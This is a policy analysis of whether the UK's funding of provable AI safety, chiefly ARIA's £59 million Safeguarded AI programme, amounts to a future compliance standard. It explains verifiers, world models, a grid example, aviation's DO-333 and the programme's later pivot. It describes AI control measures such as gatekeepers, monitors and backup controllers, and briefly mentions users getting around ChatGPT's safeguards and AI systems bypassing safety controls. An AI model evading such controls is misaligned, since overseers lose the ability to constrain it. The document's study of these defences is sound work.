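# Provable AI safety in UK government policy: a future legal standard or a research gamble?

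## What a provable safety guarantee is and when it counts as a compliance standard

Provable AI safety, also called guaranteed-safe AI, is the aim of showing by mathematical proof, not just testing, that an AI system stays within stated limits. It grew out of formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers write computer-checkable proofs that a program or chip meets a precisely written requirement. The British state has funded this work since 2024, mainly through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Ministers promised a law on the most powerful AI models during this period but did not introduce it.

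Those ministers may have expected that developers would one day have to produce such proofs, or they may only have thought the research worth funding. A government can also accept a proof as one way of meeting a rule without requiring one, which is roughly what happens in aviation. It can fund research with or without a plan for getting the results to a regulator. The ministers may also have taken no view, which would not be unusual for a technical idea on which nobody had asked them to decide.

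### The three parts of a guarantee

The usual definition comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, was running ARIA's programme at the time, so the definition is close to the one the British work started from.

On this account, an AI system is guaranteed safe when it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which is typically a proved upper limit on the probability of a stated harm. Producing this guarantee requires a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how the system's actions change them. The verifier is a program that determines whether the AI meets the specification within the world model and issues a certificate that other people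 can audit.

The world model is the least obvious of these. Without one, we can still prove things about how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a tiny change to a photograph never changes the label a classifier gives it. But most harm happens outside the computer, so a proof about harm needs some description of the world outside it.

Guarantees also vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for a person to read and check). A standard set of tests is at level 2 and a simple form of automated attack-testing is at level 4. They reserve the phrase "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to read. This is less of a problem because checking a proof is much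 easier than finding one. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it.

The specification is the part whose difficulty varies most between applications. Engineers routinely write specifications for machines with measurable tasks. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, somebody has to define "harmful", and whether advice does harm depends on facts about the reader's life that no one has put into a model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They still wanted their framework to become more than a research field, and argued that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. This was a proposal by researchers, one of them on ARIA's staff, and does not yet show what ministers think.

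### A worked example: keeping the grid at 50 hertz

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), ARIA's original statement of the programme's aims, listed balancing electricity grids among the possible early demonstrations. It is a good example because the quantity to control is a single number, the frequency of Britain's alternating current. When supply falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. *The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002* set the frequency at 50 hertz (cycles per second) and permit a variation of 1 per cent either way, from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz.

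An AI controller might decide, second by second, how much power to request from batteries and power stations. If one run is an hour of operation, the specification might require that the probability of the grid frequency leaving its permitted band during a run is at most one in a million.

The world model starts from physics. Just after a power station drops out, the grid's frequency falls at a rate of 50 × (lost power) ÷ (2 × stored energy). The stored energy, or inertia, is the kinetic energy of the heavy machines spinning in step with the grid. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British system, plans for the sudden loss of 1.8 gigawatts. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) puts the inertia remaining after such a loss at no less than 90 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, a unit of energy. At that minimum, the frequency would fall at 50 × 1.8 ÷ (2 × 90), or half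 a hertz per second. Starting from 50 hertz, it would reach the lower limit in one second if nothing responded.

So the model also needs to describe how quickly batteries respond, how often large plants fail, and how demand changes in the meantime. The verifier then has to show that the chance of a breach stays below one in a million for every starting condition the model allows.

In testing, by contrast, an engineer might run the controller for n hours and see no breach. If each hour independently has a probability p of a breach, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the "Rule of Three" and say it is very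 accurate for large n.

To get the bound down to one in a million, the engineer needs about three million clean runs. At an hour each, that is 342 years of live operation. (A single breach along the way would push the requirement up to about 4.7 million.)

In practice, testers would simulate the controller, and three million simulated hours might be feasible. But the simulator is itself a world model, so the tester has to trust it just as the prover trusts theirs. The proof's advantage is that it covers every condition its model permits, while the simulation covers only the conditions somebody happened to sample. Dalrymple's main complaint about evaluations of AI models (tests of their abilities and behaviour on chosen tasks) was that a clean result on a finite set of prompts gives little confidence about prompts outside the set.

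The 3/n rule overstates how much testing shows about a chatbot's safety, because it assumes that the conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test. Users who want to break a model's safeguards look for the inputs the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation before its public release. Users got around its safety precautions within a day of that release.

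### What the proof still takes on trust

The one-in-a-million figure holds inside the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation for the guarantee outside it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

In the grid example, a run with one step per second has 3,600 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of staying in the band falls to about 99.64 per cent, and the limit on breaches rises from the proved one in a million runs to roughly one in 280. To keep the modelling error over a run no larger than the original bound, ε would have to be below about three in ten billion. This is a worst case, since not every modelling error leads to a breach, but it suggests that the effort in such a project ought to go into making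 the model accurate.

Real grid models give some idea of how hard that is. NESO's frequency report is a statistical risk assessment, not a formal proof, but it relies on the same kind of model. It estimated that the frequency would fall to 49.2 hertz once in 23 years, and to 48.8 hertz, where automatic disconnection of customers begins, once in 30. A year earlier, the estimate for 49.2 hertz had been once in 29 years. It changed mainly because NESO had reconsidered how often two plants fail together. NESO also left validation of the model's code out of its assurance review, saying it would have taken too long.

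The energy regulator, Ofgem, commissioned an outside review of this work from Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at Strathclyde. In *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) thought the general approach sound and many of the simplifications reasonable, but found little evidence that the simulations matched real events. The model treats Great Britain as a single point with a single frequency, but after a disturbance the frequency differs slightly from place to place, and protective equipment reacts to what it measures locally.

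On 9 August 2019 a short circuit on one overhead line triggered the loss of two large generating units, and many small generators also disconnected. The grid frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and more than one million customers lost power, Energy Live News reported. Bell observed that NESO's category of simultaneous failures seemed to cover only faults arising at the plants, although a network fault had caused both losses in 2019. A proof built on a model with that gap would have been valid but would not have covered the accident.

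People also have to trust the specification. Bell understood operating practice to allow a dip as low as 49.2 hertz, provided the frequency climbs back above 49.5 within 60 seconds. Under the specification imagined above, that dip is a breach. Somebody has to choose between the two versions and decide what probability is acceptable. NESO's method has no way of judging the acceptable probability, and Bell recommended that the industry discuss it. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that mathematics won't settle these questions, and say the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation.

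For a proof to hold for a real machine, the proof checker must also be correct, the running software must be the software in the proof, and the hardware must work as expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis that ARIA issued in May 2026, Ammann treats it as an open problem how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

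Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down, where a regulator can challenge them. The point about writing assumptions down seems right, and for a regulator it may be the most attractive feature of the approach. The claim that every method rests on assumptions is a little too simple, because a trial on the live system samples the real world, including the parts nobody thought to model. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this by proposing monitors that watch for signs that the model is wrong and a backup controller that takes over when it is.

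### How a proof became compliance evidence in aviation

Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it", and gives as one example a regulator accepting a company's safety case. Here, a compliance standard means a requirement, or an officially accepted way of meeting one, that a regulator can check a company against. The clearest precedent for using formal proof in this way is in aircraft software.

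Makers of airliners show that their software is fit to fly by following a standard called DO-178C. They used to do this almost entirely by testing. Under the previous version, DO-178B, a company could offer a proof instead of a test, but it was entirely up to the company to convince the certification authority, according to HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). Companies complained that there were no objective criteria for judging a formal-methods project. RTCA, the American body behind the standard, responded by publishing a supplement, DO-333, in December 2011. The catalogue entry for RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011) still lists it as active and current.

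DO-333 lets proofs replace some testing, which Airbus had negotiated permission to do before the supplement existed. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the company's method. For each small unit of code, an engineer writes down in logic what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards. A proof tool then tries to show that the code always gets from the first condition to the second. Airbus called this "unit proof" and used it in place of some unit testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. The company found that it took less effort overall than unit testing, largely because proofs are easy to repeat when the code changes.

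Testers normally also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. That measure has no meaning for a proof, so DO-333 puts four other checks in its place:

- each requirement has its proof, and each assumption behind the proof has a justification;
- the requirements between them cover all the inputs and outputs;
- no data flows through the program in ways the design did not intend;
- no code is present that answers to no requirement, something people must establish by review or by other non-formal analysis.

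Airbus still tested how the units work together, how they keep time and how they behave on the actual hardware. It also analysed the compiler's output to make sure that what it had proved about the source code still held for the code on the aircraft.

The supplement was slow to attract users after its official acceptance. Early on, NASA had commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, which NASA's *DO 333 case studies* presents to help applicants and certification authorities. Yet Moy (2017) reported in the trade magazine *Military Embedded Systems* that no certification project had acknowledged using the supplement five years after its adoption, and blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, and so had good reason to report any use of the supplement.

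DO-333 is instructive for British AI policy because it had to change so little. Aircraft makers already had to get their software certified by an authority that could refuse, and the supplement only added criteria for a new kind of evidence. When ARIA's programme began in 2024, no British regulator had to approve a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before release, so there was no approval process to which such criteria could be added. The grid shows a different gap, which is that the law can set a limit without requiring proof that it is met. The law fixes the frequency band, but by Bell's account the industry's security standard does not generally specify how to prove compliance.

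### Five levels of official commitment

The possible positions run from firm obligation to silence, and each British case belongs on one of five levels:

1. **Required by law.** A statute or regulation obliges a developer to supply a formal guarantee. A duty to be safe, or to run tests, is not enough.
2. **Accepted as a way to comply.** Official guidance or a recognised standard names formal proof as one means of meeting a requirement. DO-333 is at this level.
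3. **Funded with a route into regulation.** The state pays for the research and also states how the results would reach a rule: which regulator, which power, or which standard.
4. **Funded as research only.** The state pays, and the documents give no such route.
5. **Not mentioned.**

Only the top two levels amount to a compliance standard. Level 3 would be decent evidence that the government had a future standard in mind. The line between levels 3 and 4 is the hardest to draw, because research proposals often express hopes of influence. Ammann, for example, describes a regulator accepting a safety case. This shows how a proof might be useful, but Ammann names no specific regulator or legal power, so the example is not enough on its own to reach level 3.

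The weight of a statement also depends on who makes it. A minister's statement to Parliament can commit the government. A strategy paper drafted by officials and signed by a minister is good evidence of policy, but weaker evidence of the minister's own views. A funded researcher's ambitions show only what the funding might lead to.

Level 5 needs the most care because a document can leave out formal proof for many reasons. Its subject may have been economic growth, its writers may have thought "assurance" or "safety case" covered the matter, or ministers may have discussed the idea and decided to say nothing for now. Silence is therefore weak evidence that ministers had rejected the idea, and not much better evidence that they had never heard of it. It is stronger evidence in a paper that sets out to list the available methods of showing that AI is safe, because a reader would expect that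 list to include proof.

### The bodies and ministers involved

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led AI policy from its creation in February 2023 until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished it. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that DSIT merged with the Department for Business and Trade and that the digital brief went to the culture department. The merged ministry is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as named in the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary* (2026).

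ARIA, which Parliament created by a 2022 Act, works at arm's length from ministers. Ministers provide its budget, but its own programme directors choose what to fund, so an ARIA document is not a statement of government policy.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests and researches frontier AI from inside government. It is not a regulator and cannot give companies orders. In 2024, Dalrymple said that AISI's technical work informs policy very directly, while ARIA's is fundamental research that might open up new options in three to ten years.

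Burnham took over from Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026 (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham's cabinet*). Liz Kendall left the government the same day, and Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, reported that Jonathan Reynolds would take on science as well as business.

| Prime minister | In office | Secretary of state | In post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | October 2022 to 5 July 2024 | Michelle Donelan, DSIT (Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave, April to July 2023) | February 2023 to July 2024 |
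| Keir Starmer (Labour) | 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026 | Peter Kyle, DSIT | July 2024 to September 2025 |
| | | Liz Kendall, DSIT | September 2025 to July 2026 |
| Andy Burnham (Labour) | from 20 July 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds, business and science | from July 2026 |

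## The launch of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2022 to 2024

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI on 11 April 2024, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and about three months before Labour took office. The Labour ministers who promised a law on AI therefore inherited the programme. The Conservatives had not chosen it either, because under the law that created ARIA, the agency chooses its own programmes.

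### What the 2022 Act lets ministers do

Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ARIA may carry out research, develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and share it, or pay others to do so. It has no power to set rules for companies or check that they follow them. Section 3 allows the agency to give particular weight to research that "carries a high risk of failure". According to the Act's explanatory notes, it is likely that "only a small fraction" of ARIA's most ambitious goals will be fully achieved.

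Ministers can give ARIA orders only where they consider it necessary or expedient for national security. One example in the notes is an order to stop an activity or a partnership. A minister who saw frontier AI as a security matter could in theory use this power on Safeguarded AI, but could not order ARIA to develop a compliance standard just because the government wanted one.

Ministers' other powers over the agency are weaker. The secretary of state pays ARIA's grant, can attach conditions to it, appoints the chair and can demand information, but cannot dissolve the agency before 2032. The grant conditions could be the strongest of these powers because the Act doesn't limit their content, but according to the notes, typical conditions are ordinary rules about handling public money.

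Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that each programme had to pass four internal tests (*Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). It had to be transformative if it worked, different from what others were funding, clearly defined, and responsibly designed with regard to regulation and ethics. None of the tests required a government department or a regulator to want the results.

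So a minister can be keen to fund ARIA without endorsing any of its programmes, and may even think provable AI safety is hopeless. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Gur told MPs that the agency had committed roughly £450 million to research. Safeguarded AI's whole budget would be about 13 per cent of that.

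Outsiders don't always distinguish ARIA from the government. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) described ARIA as "the UK Government's". This is fair in that the government funds ARIA, but it isn't evidence of what ministers thought of the research.

### Three technical areas and £59 million

ARIA announced a four-year budget of £59 million in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). In the original thesis, Dalrymple split the work into three technical areas, each meant to address a claim made by sceptics.

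The first area, scaffolding, addressed the claim that no formal specification can capture real-world safety. ARIA wanted a tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use to write world models and specifications, and a program to check proofs about them. Models from different fields had to fit together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for electricity in a grid model. The first call for proposals covered only the theory behind this tool. It offered up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK's funding listing.

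The second area, machine learning, addressed the objection that an AI system trained to provably satisfy such a specification could not compete economically. It aimed to train a controller for a complex system in simulation, and the controller had to have proven safety bounds and still outperform controllers without them. According to its page on funding calls, ARIA earmarked £18 million for this work, just under a third of the budget, to go to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA later cancelled the strand.

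Dalrymple planned to make the scaffolding open-source but keep most of the machine-learning work secret. A method for making AI reliably satisfy any specification would also work for harmful ones, and he accepted in the thesis that success would make misuse substantially easier.

The third area, applications, addressed the worry that companies would keep using ordinary AI even if a provably safe kind existed. ARIA hoped that by the end of the programme at least one organisation would be using such a system in its real operations. The plan relied on commercial adoption, with a company choosing the system because it worked better than what it had before.

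Dalrymple wanted the final demonstration to show a safeguarded system beating existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds. Electricity balancing was an obvious candidate, since ARIA put its cost in Britain at £7 billion for 2022/3. Other candidates included supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

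The criteria for choosing a domain were that scientists should already understand the system, be able to measure it, and be able to predict it despite small differences in starting conditions. Ideally, the only difficulty would be the number of interacting parts. A power grid roughly fits that description, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't, because its surroundings include whatever its users do with its answers. Labour's promised law concerned the most powerful general-purpose models, so a successful demonstration on the grid would have left the hardest part of the legal question open.

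### How the gatekeeper would work

The gatekeeper was the centre of the original plan. It would let an AI system's actions through only if they met the specification. Dalrymple described a workflow in which frontier AI does most of the labour and people or simple programs check the results. For the grid controller discussed earlier, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and a frontier model together build the world model and write the specification. Teams of people then audit the world model, since every later step relies on it.
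2. Developers adapt a copy of a frontier model into a specialised controller that is easier to verify. Training can leave out actions that the verifier would reject, and when the verifier finds a case in which the controller breaks the specification, that case goes back into training.
3. Another adapted copy searches for a proof that the chance of a breach stays below the limit. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the result.
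4. People decide whether to deploy the controller, with the proved limit in front of them.
5. During operation, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model. If the verifier can no longer show that the main controller is safe, a backup takes over. The backup may perform worse but has stronger guarantees.

In TNW's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024), Dalrymple described the programme's approach as a middle way between finite testing and relying purely on formal logic, which might mean redeveloping AI capabilities from scratch.

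A proof checker can't catch mistakes in the world model, so the plan relied on human auditors to find them, and also on the monitor once the controller was running.

Dalrymple also loosened the required guarantee soon after publishing the first version of the thesis in February 2024. The revised version admits methods at level 7 of the ten-level scale for verifiers, one level below where Dalrymple and colleagues start to use the term "strong guarantees". A level 7 method estimates the probability of harm, searches for the worst case, and gets closer to the right answer with more computing, but it doesn't give a margin of error when the computing stops. This would matter a great deal to a regulator, who needs a figure to compare with a legal limit when making a decision.

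### The case for reading the programme as groundwork

Some of ARIA's language sounds like preparation for a future standard. On its programme page, ARIA promised to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". In the tender notice, it undertook to develop guarantees like those "we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation". In both industries, an operator has to satisfy a regulator before it may start. The comparison suggests that AI developers might one day have to do the same, and Dalrymple argued for roughly that elsewhere in 2024.

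The thesis is more specific in its passage on intellectual property. ARIA ruled out ordinary patents on the scaffolding, mainly to speed up adoption. Dalrymple's further reason was that the scaffolding might eventually support a "global assurance mechanism", which a patchwork of private rights would hinder. Different parties could use the mechanism to check certificates from one another's AI systems "proving compliance with internationally agreed norms". This reason seems better evidence than the slogans, because it helped to settle how ARIA would license the work.

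Dalrymple also hoped that the leading players in AI would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. An appendix to the thesis models this as a game between two players, each of whom can either accept the restriction or carry on with ordinary frontier AI. The outcome depends largely on how much the players would give up by accepting the restriction.

If the restriction lasts T years, during which guaranteed AI earns only a fraction a of what unrestricted AI would have earned, and full earnings follow, then the share of the total value that a player keeps is a(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ. Dalrymple discounted future income at 5.33 per cent a year, so γ is 1 ÷ 1.0533. For the situation after a successful programme, the appendix takes T as 10 years and a as 16.9 per cent, so players keep about 66 per cent of the value.

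The players' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Dalrymple thought the prevailing view was that guaranteed AI needed 30 years of research and would earn 3 per cent of what ordinary AI earned in the meantime. With those figures, the formula gives about 23 per cent, and neither player wants the agreement. A successful programme was supposed to move opinion to 13 years and 6 per cent, which gives about 54 per cent. In Dalrymple's model, that makes the game a "stag hunt", in which each player does best by accepting the restriction as long as the other does too.

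The result depends on how dangerous ordinary frontier AI is assumed to be. If the players think an accident is unlikely, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from an agreement but each would gain more by breaking it. The model is very simple, with two players and a few guessed parameters, so it is best read as an account of Dalrymple's hopes.

All this is real evidence of groundwork, but the standard that Dalrymple, the programme's founder, had in view was an international norm among developers of frontier AI, with no particular role for ministers. A stag-hunt agreement holds because each party prefers to keep it. The parties need a way to check on each other, which the certificates would provide, but they don't need a British statute, and Dalrymple did not propose one in the thesis.

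### The case for reading it as a research bet

ARIA acknowledged that most people expected the approach to fail. It wrote on the programme page that very little research had gone into quantitative guarantees "because they're considered impossible or impractical". In the thesis, Dalrymple described the objection that the method wouldn't work, or would take too long and deliver too little compared with using frontier models directly.

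This would count against a proposal at most funding bodies, but it counted in favour at ARIA because the agency looks for important research that nobody else is likely to fund. Matt Clifford, then its chair, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2024 that only a fraction of the programmes would succeed and that this was "by design". ARIA would be comfortable if all but one of its early programmes missed their stated objectives. Those odds would hardly have suited a government that was counting on formal guarantees for a future law.

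Clifford also said that ARIA tries to make sure somebody has an incentive to pick up the work when its funding runs out, and spoke of finding "the right scale-up funders". No comparable arrangement existed for handing results to a regulator.

The wording about standards is weaker evidence than it seems. "Safety standards" can mean rules or a level of safety, as when people say an airline has high standards, and the rest of the programme page fits the second meaning at least as well. The tender notice adds little, because its passage on nuclear power and aviation repeats the programme page word for word. In the legally required part of the notice, ARIA classed the contract as "research services" and set its length at 12 months.

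Dalrymple compared the programme to HACMS, an earlier research project that used formal verification to protect a small drone from hackers. It was run by DARPA, the American military research agency on which Britain partly modelled ARIA. Dalrymple told TNW that such proofs can rule out vulnerabilities, though only under assumptions about how an attacker could physically interfere with the machine. HACMS is a good precedent for showing that a technique works, but is less useful for showing how one becomes a legal requirement.

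Dalrymple named no regulator among the partners in the thesis, so the research had no route to one. The only British public body with a role was AISI. ARIA planned to contribute to AISI's work on "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for systems with guarantees of this kind, which gave the research a route to government experts.

ARIA funded people to think about governance. Dalrymple wanted the scaffolding area to include ways for those affected by a system to decide which risks are acceptable and whether the system should go ahead. ARIA's page on these grants lists six teams, whose backgrounds include economics, law, policy and philosophy. Their research on how such decisions could be made might one day be useful to a regulator, but the teams have no authority to make the decisions themselves.

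The absence of regulators is a little surprising, because several of the candidate domains already had one. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency authorises clinical trials, the Civil Aviation Authority certifies aircraft, and Ofgem regulates the electricity networks. In aviation, at least, a regulator could have considered proofs under existing procedures, much as certifiers of aircraft software did before DO-333. If ARIA had named one of these regulators and explained how that regulator would use the results, the programme would have had a route into regulation in at least one industry.

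As launched, the programme belongs at level 4, research without a stated route into rules. The passage on compliance with international norms is the strongest argument for level 3, but those norms did not exist, and Dalrymple did not identify who would write them or which British authority would apply them.

### What ministers said about it

ARIA's launch statement quoted Dalrymple and Gur, both from the agency, but no minister. Ministers could naturally have mentioned Safeguarded AI in five replies to Parliament between October 2024 and January 2026, but they mentioned neither the programme nor ARIA.

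The first opportunity to mention ARIA's £59 million was a written question about what the government was doing to support AI research. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, records the answer from Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT. Clark cited more than £1 billion from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and AISI's grants of up to £200,000 for projects on AI risk, but did not mention the ARIA money.

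In July 2025 Clark answered an MP's question about whether the government would fund research into the reliability and auditability of AI models whose outputs vary from run to run. This question was closer to the programme's subject, and Parallel Parliament files it under national security. Clark's answer covered the national AI plan, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, total research spending and UKRI.

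Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, praised AISI for testing over 30 models when he replied to a Commons debate in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). He also spoke of support for companies whose AI products are "proven to be safe for sale and use". He was talking about the market for AI assurance, the government's broad term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and nothing in the speech suggests that "proven" meant mathematical proof.

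In a House of Lords debate on the risks of advanced AI in January 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, one peer complained that there was "nothing that amounts to a full guarantee" that superintelligence would stay under control, and asked the minister for detail on technical solutions. The minister described AISI's testing and its Alignment Project, a fund of up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable. The minister did not discuss ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, although its budget was almost four times as large and its stated purpose was to provide guarantees.

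Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in both the business and science departments, gave much the same answer on 29 January, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Narayan also pointed to AISI in written answers about the possible loss of control over AI in December 2025 and March 2026. By March, the Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million.

The UK government's July 2025 press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentioned Safeguarded AI, although it was announcing a different programme, the Alignment Project. The mention came from Nora Ammann, then Safeguarded AI's technical specialist at ARIA.

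There may be a passing ministerial reference elsewhere in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, but these replies are where one would most expect to find it. Ministers may have left ARIA to speak for itself because it is independent. That can't fully explain its absence, since UKRI also operates at arm's length from ministers and Clark listed its spending. A simpler explanation is that AISI is part of the department whose officials brief the minister, so its work is the first they draw on. Neither explanation requires ministers to have considered formal guarantees and rejected them. The replies are most consistent with ministers having had no view on whether such guarantees should become a standard, and perhaps no occasion to form one.

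The same gap was still there in a September 2026 letter to Narayan from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies were still enough, and how the government expected developers to stop their systems from bypassing safety controls. Separate questions about ARIA concerned Clifford's new job at the AI company Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Clifford stepped down over the job three days after the letter. Onwurah did not ask whether the agency's research on guarantees could help with the safety problem in the first half of the letter.

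## The programme's change of direction in 2025 and 2026

By the time Onwurah wrote to Narayan in September 2026, ARIA had restructured Safeguarded AI around a narrower aim. In 2024, Dalrymple had hoped that powerful AI would eventually run only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA now mainly funds tools that help AI agents write ordinary software and prove it correct, starting with software that keeps attackers out.

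### What ARIA cancelled and what it funded instead

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. It had planned for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million award. Applications had almost closed when Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, gives his account of what followed. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and Gur, then still chief executive, approved the decision on a call.

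The £18 million moved to the tools strand, previously called scaffolding. Dalrymple had designed these tools for controllers of physical systems, and now wanted them to also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

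Early in 2026 ARIA changed the applications strand too. It dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, let the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still lists the grid controller as a possible application but puts cybersecurity first. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

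ARIA issued the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. Each team builds a piece of security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, working in eight-week sprints, and a separate "red team" tries to break the software. The award is £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*. ARIA asked in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* whether these methods could support a "Y2K-scale effort" to protect critical systems, as large as the work that prepared computers for the year 2000. It has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million, more than a third of the programme's £59 million.

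### Faster AI and a fading consensus

ARIA gave two reasons for the change, about six months apart. The first, in November 2025, was the speed of AI progress. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop to arrive without ARIA's help. By May, Ammann could cite a model that had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

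On its own, this was a reason for ARIA to spend the money differently. It could still have kept the gatekeeper as its goal and waited for ordinary frontier models to become good enough to operate it. In November, ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

Ammann added the second reason in the May thesis, writing that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". Ammann summarised the original programme as an effort to build agreement that powerful AI "should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks". ARIA would instead work on making society more resilient.

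The second reason matters more for a future legal standard. "Powerful AI should only deploy through a gatekeeper" is already most of a rule because it sets a condition on deployment, though a legislature would still have to define "powerful", choose an inspector and set a penalty. The new aims contain no such condition, so a company can release any model with or without a verified firewall.

Ammann does not explain in the thesis why consensus had become less likely. ARIA's notice about the applications strand comes closest to an explanation. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It now said that the pace of progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" ("dual-use" means useful for both good and harm). A gatekeeper does not protect people if others can bypass it by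 getting an equally capable model elsewhere.

Dalrymple's 2024 model of an agreement between AI developers, which had only two players, suggests the same difficulty. Openly available AI models add more players, and such an agreement gets harder to maintain as the number grows.

Faster progress alone does little damage in that model. Halving what guaranteed AI earns during the restriction lowers the share of the total value that players keep from about 66 per cent to 63 per cent. However, the formula assumes steady earnings, so it may understate what a company would lose by holding back while its rivals moved ahead.

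### What was left for regulators

ARIA also dropped the promise of "safety standards" from its short description of the programme, and now talks about using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. The old phrase was weak evidence of a planned legal standard, so its removal is only weak evidence against one.

Two regulatory ideas remained in the thesis. One is the example of a regulator accepting a company's safety case, from a passage on how organisations could exchange proofs. A company may refuse to hand over the code that its proof is about, so Ammann suggests adapting existing techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A regulator of frontier AI would probably need something like this, since developers guard their models closely. In the thesis, it is a research problem that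 isn't tied to a particular regulator.

The other is a hope of changing what the standards and governance communities, among others, believe "is achievable". Ammann calls this "discursive impact" and expects it to build up slowly as people see working systems with guarantees. Gur had already said in ARIA (2024) that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety". In 2024 this hope accompanied a plan for developers to restrict themselves, but by 2026 persuasion was most of what remained.

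Persuasion by example can work. Airbus was using proofs in place of some tests before RTCA wrote the supplement that set criteria for such proofs. Because that precedent concerns software, the new focus may have made it more likely that some regulator will one day accept evidence produced with ARIA's tools, but it has also made that evidence less likely to be about a frontier AI model.

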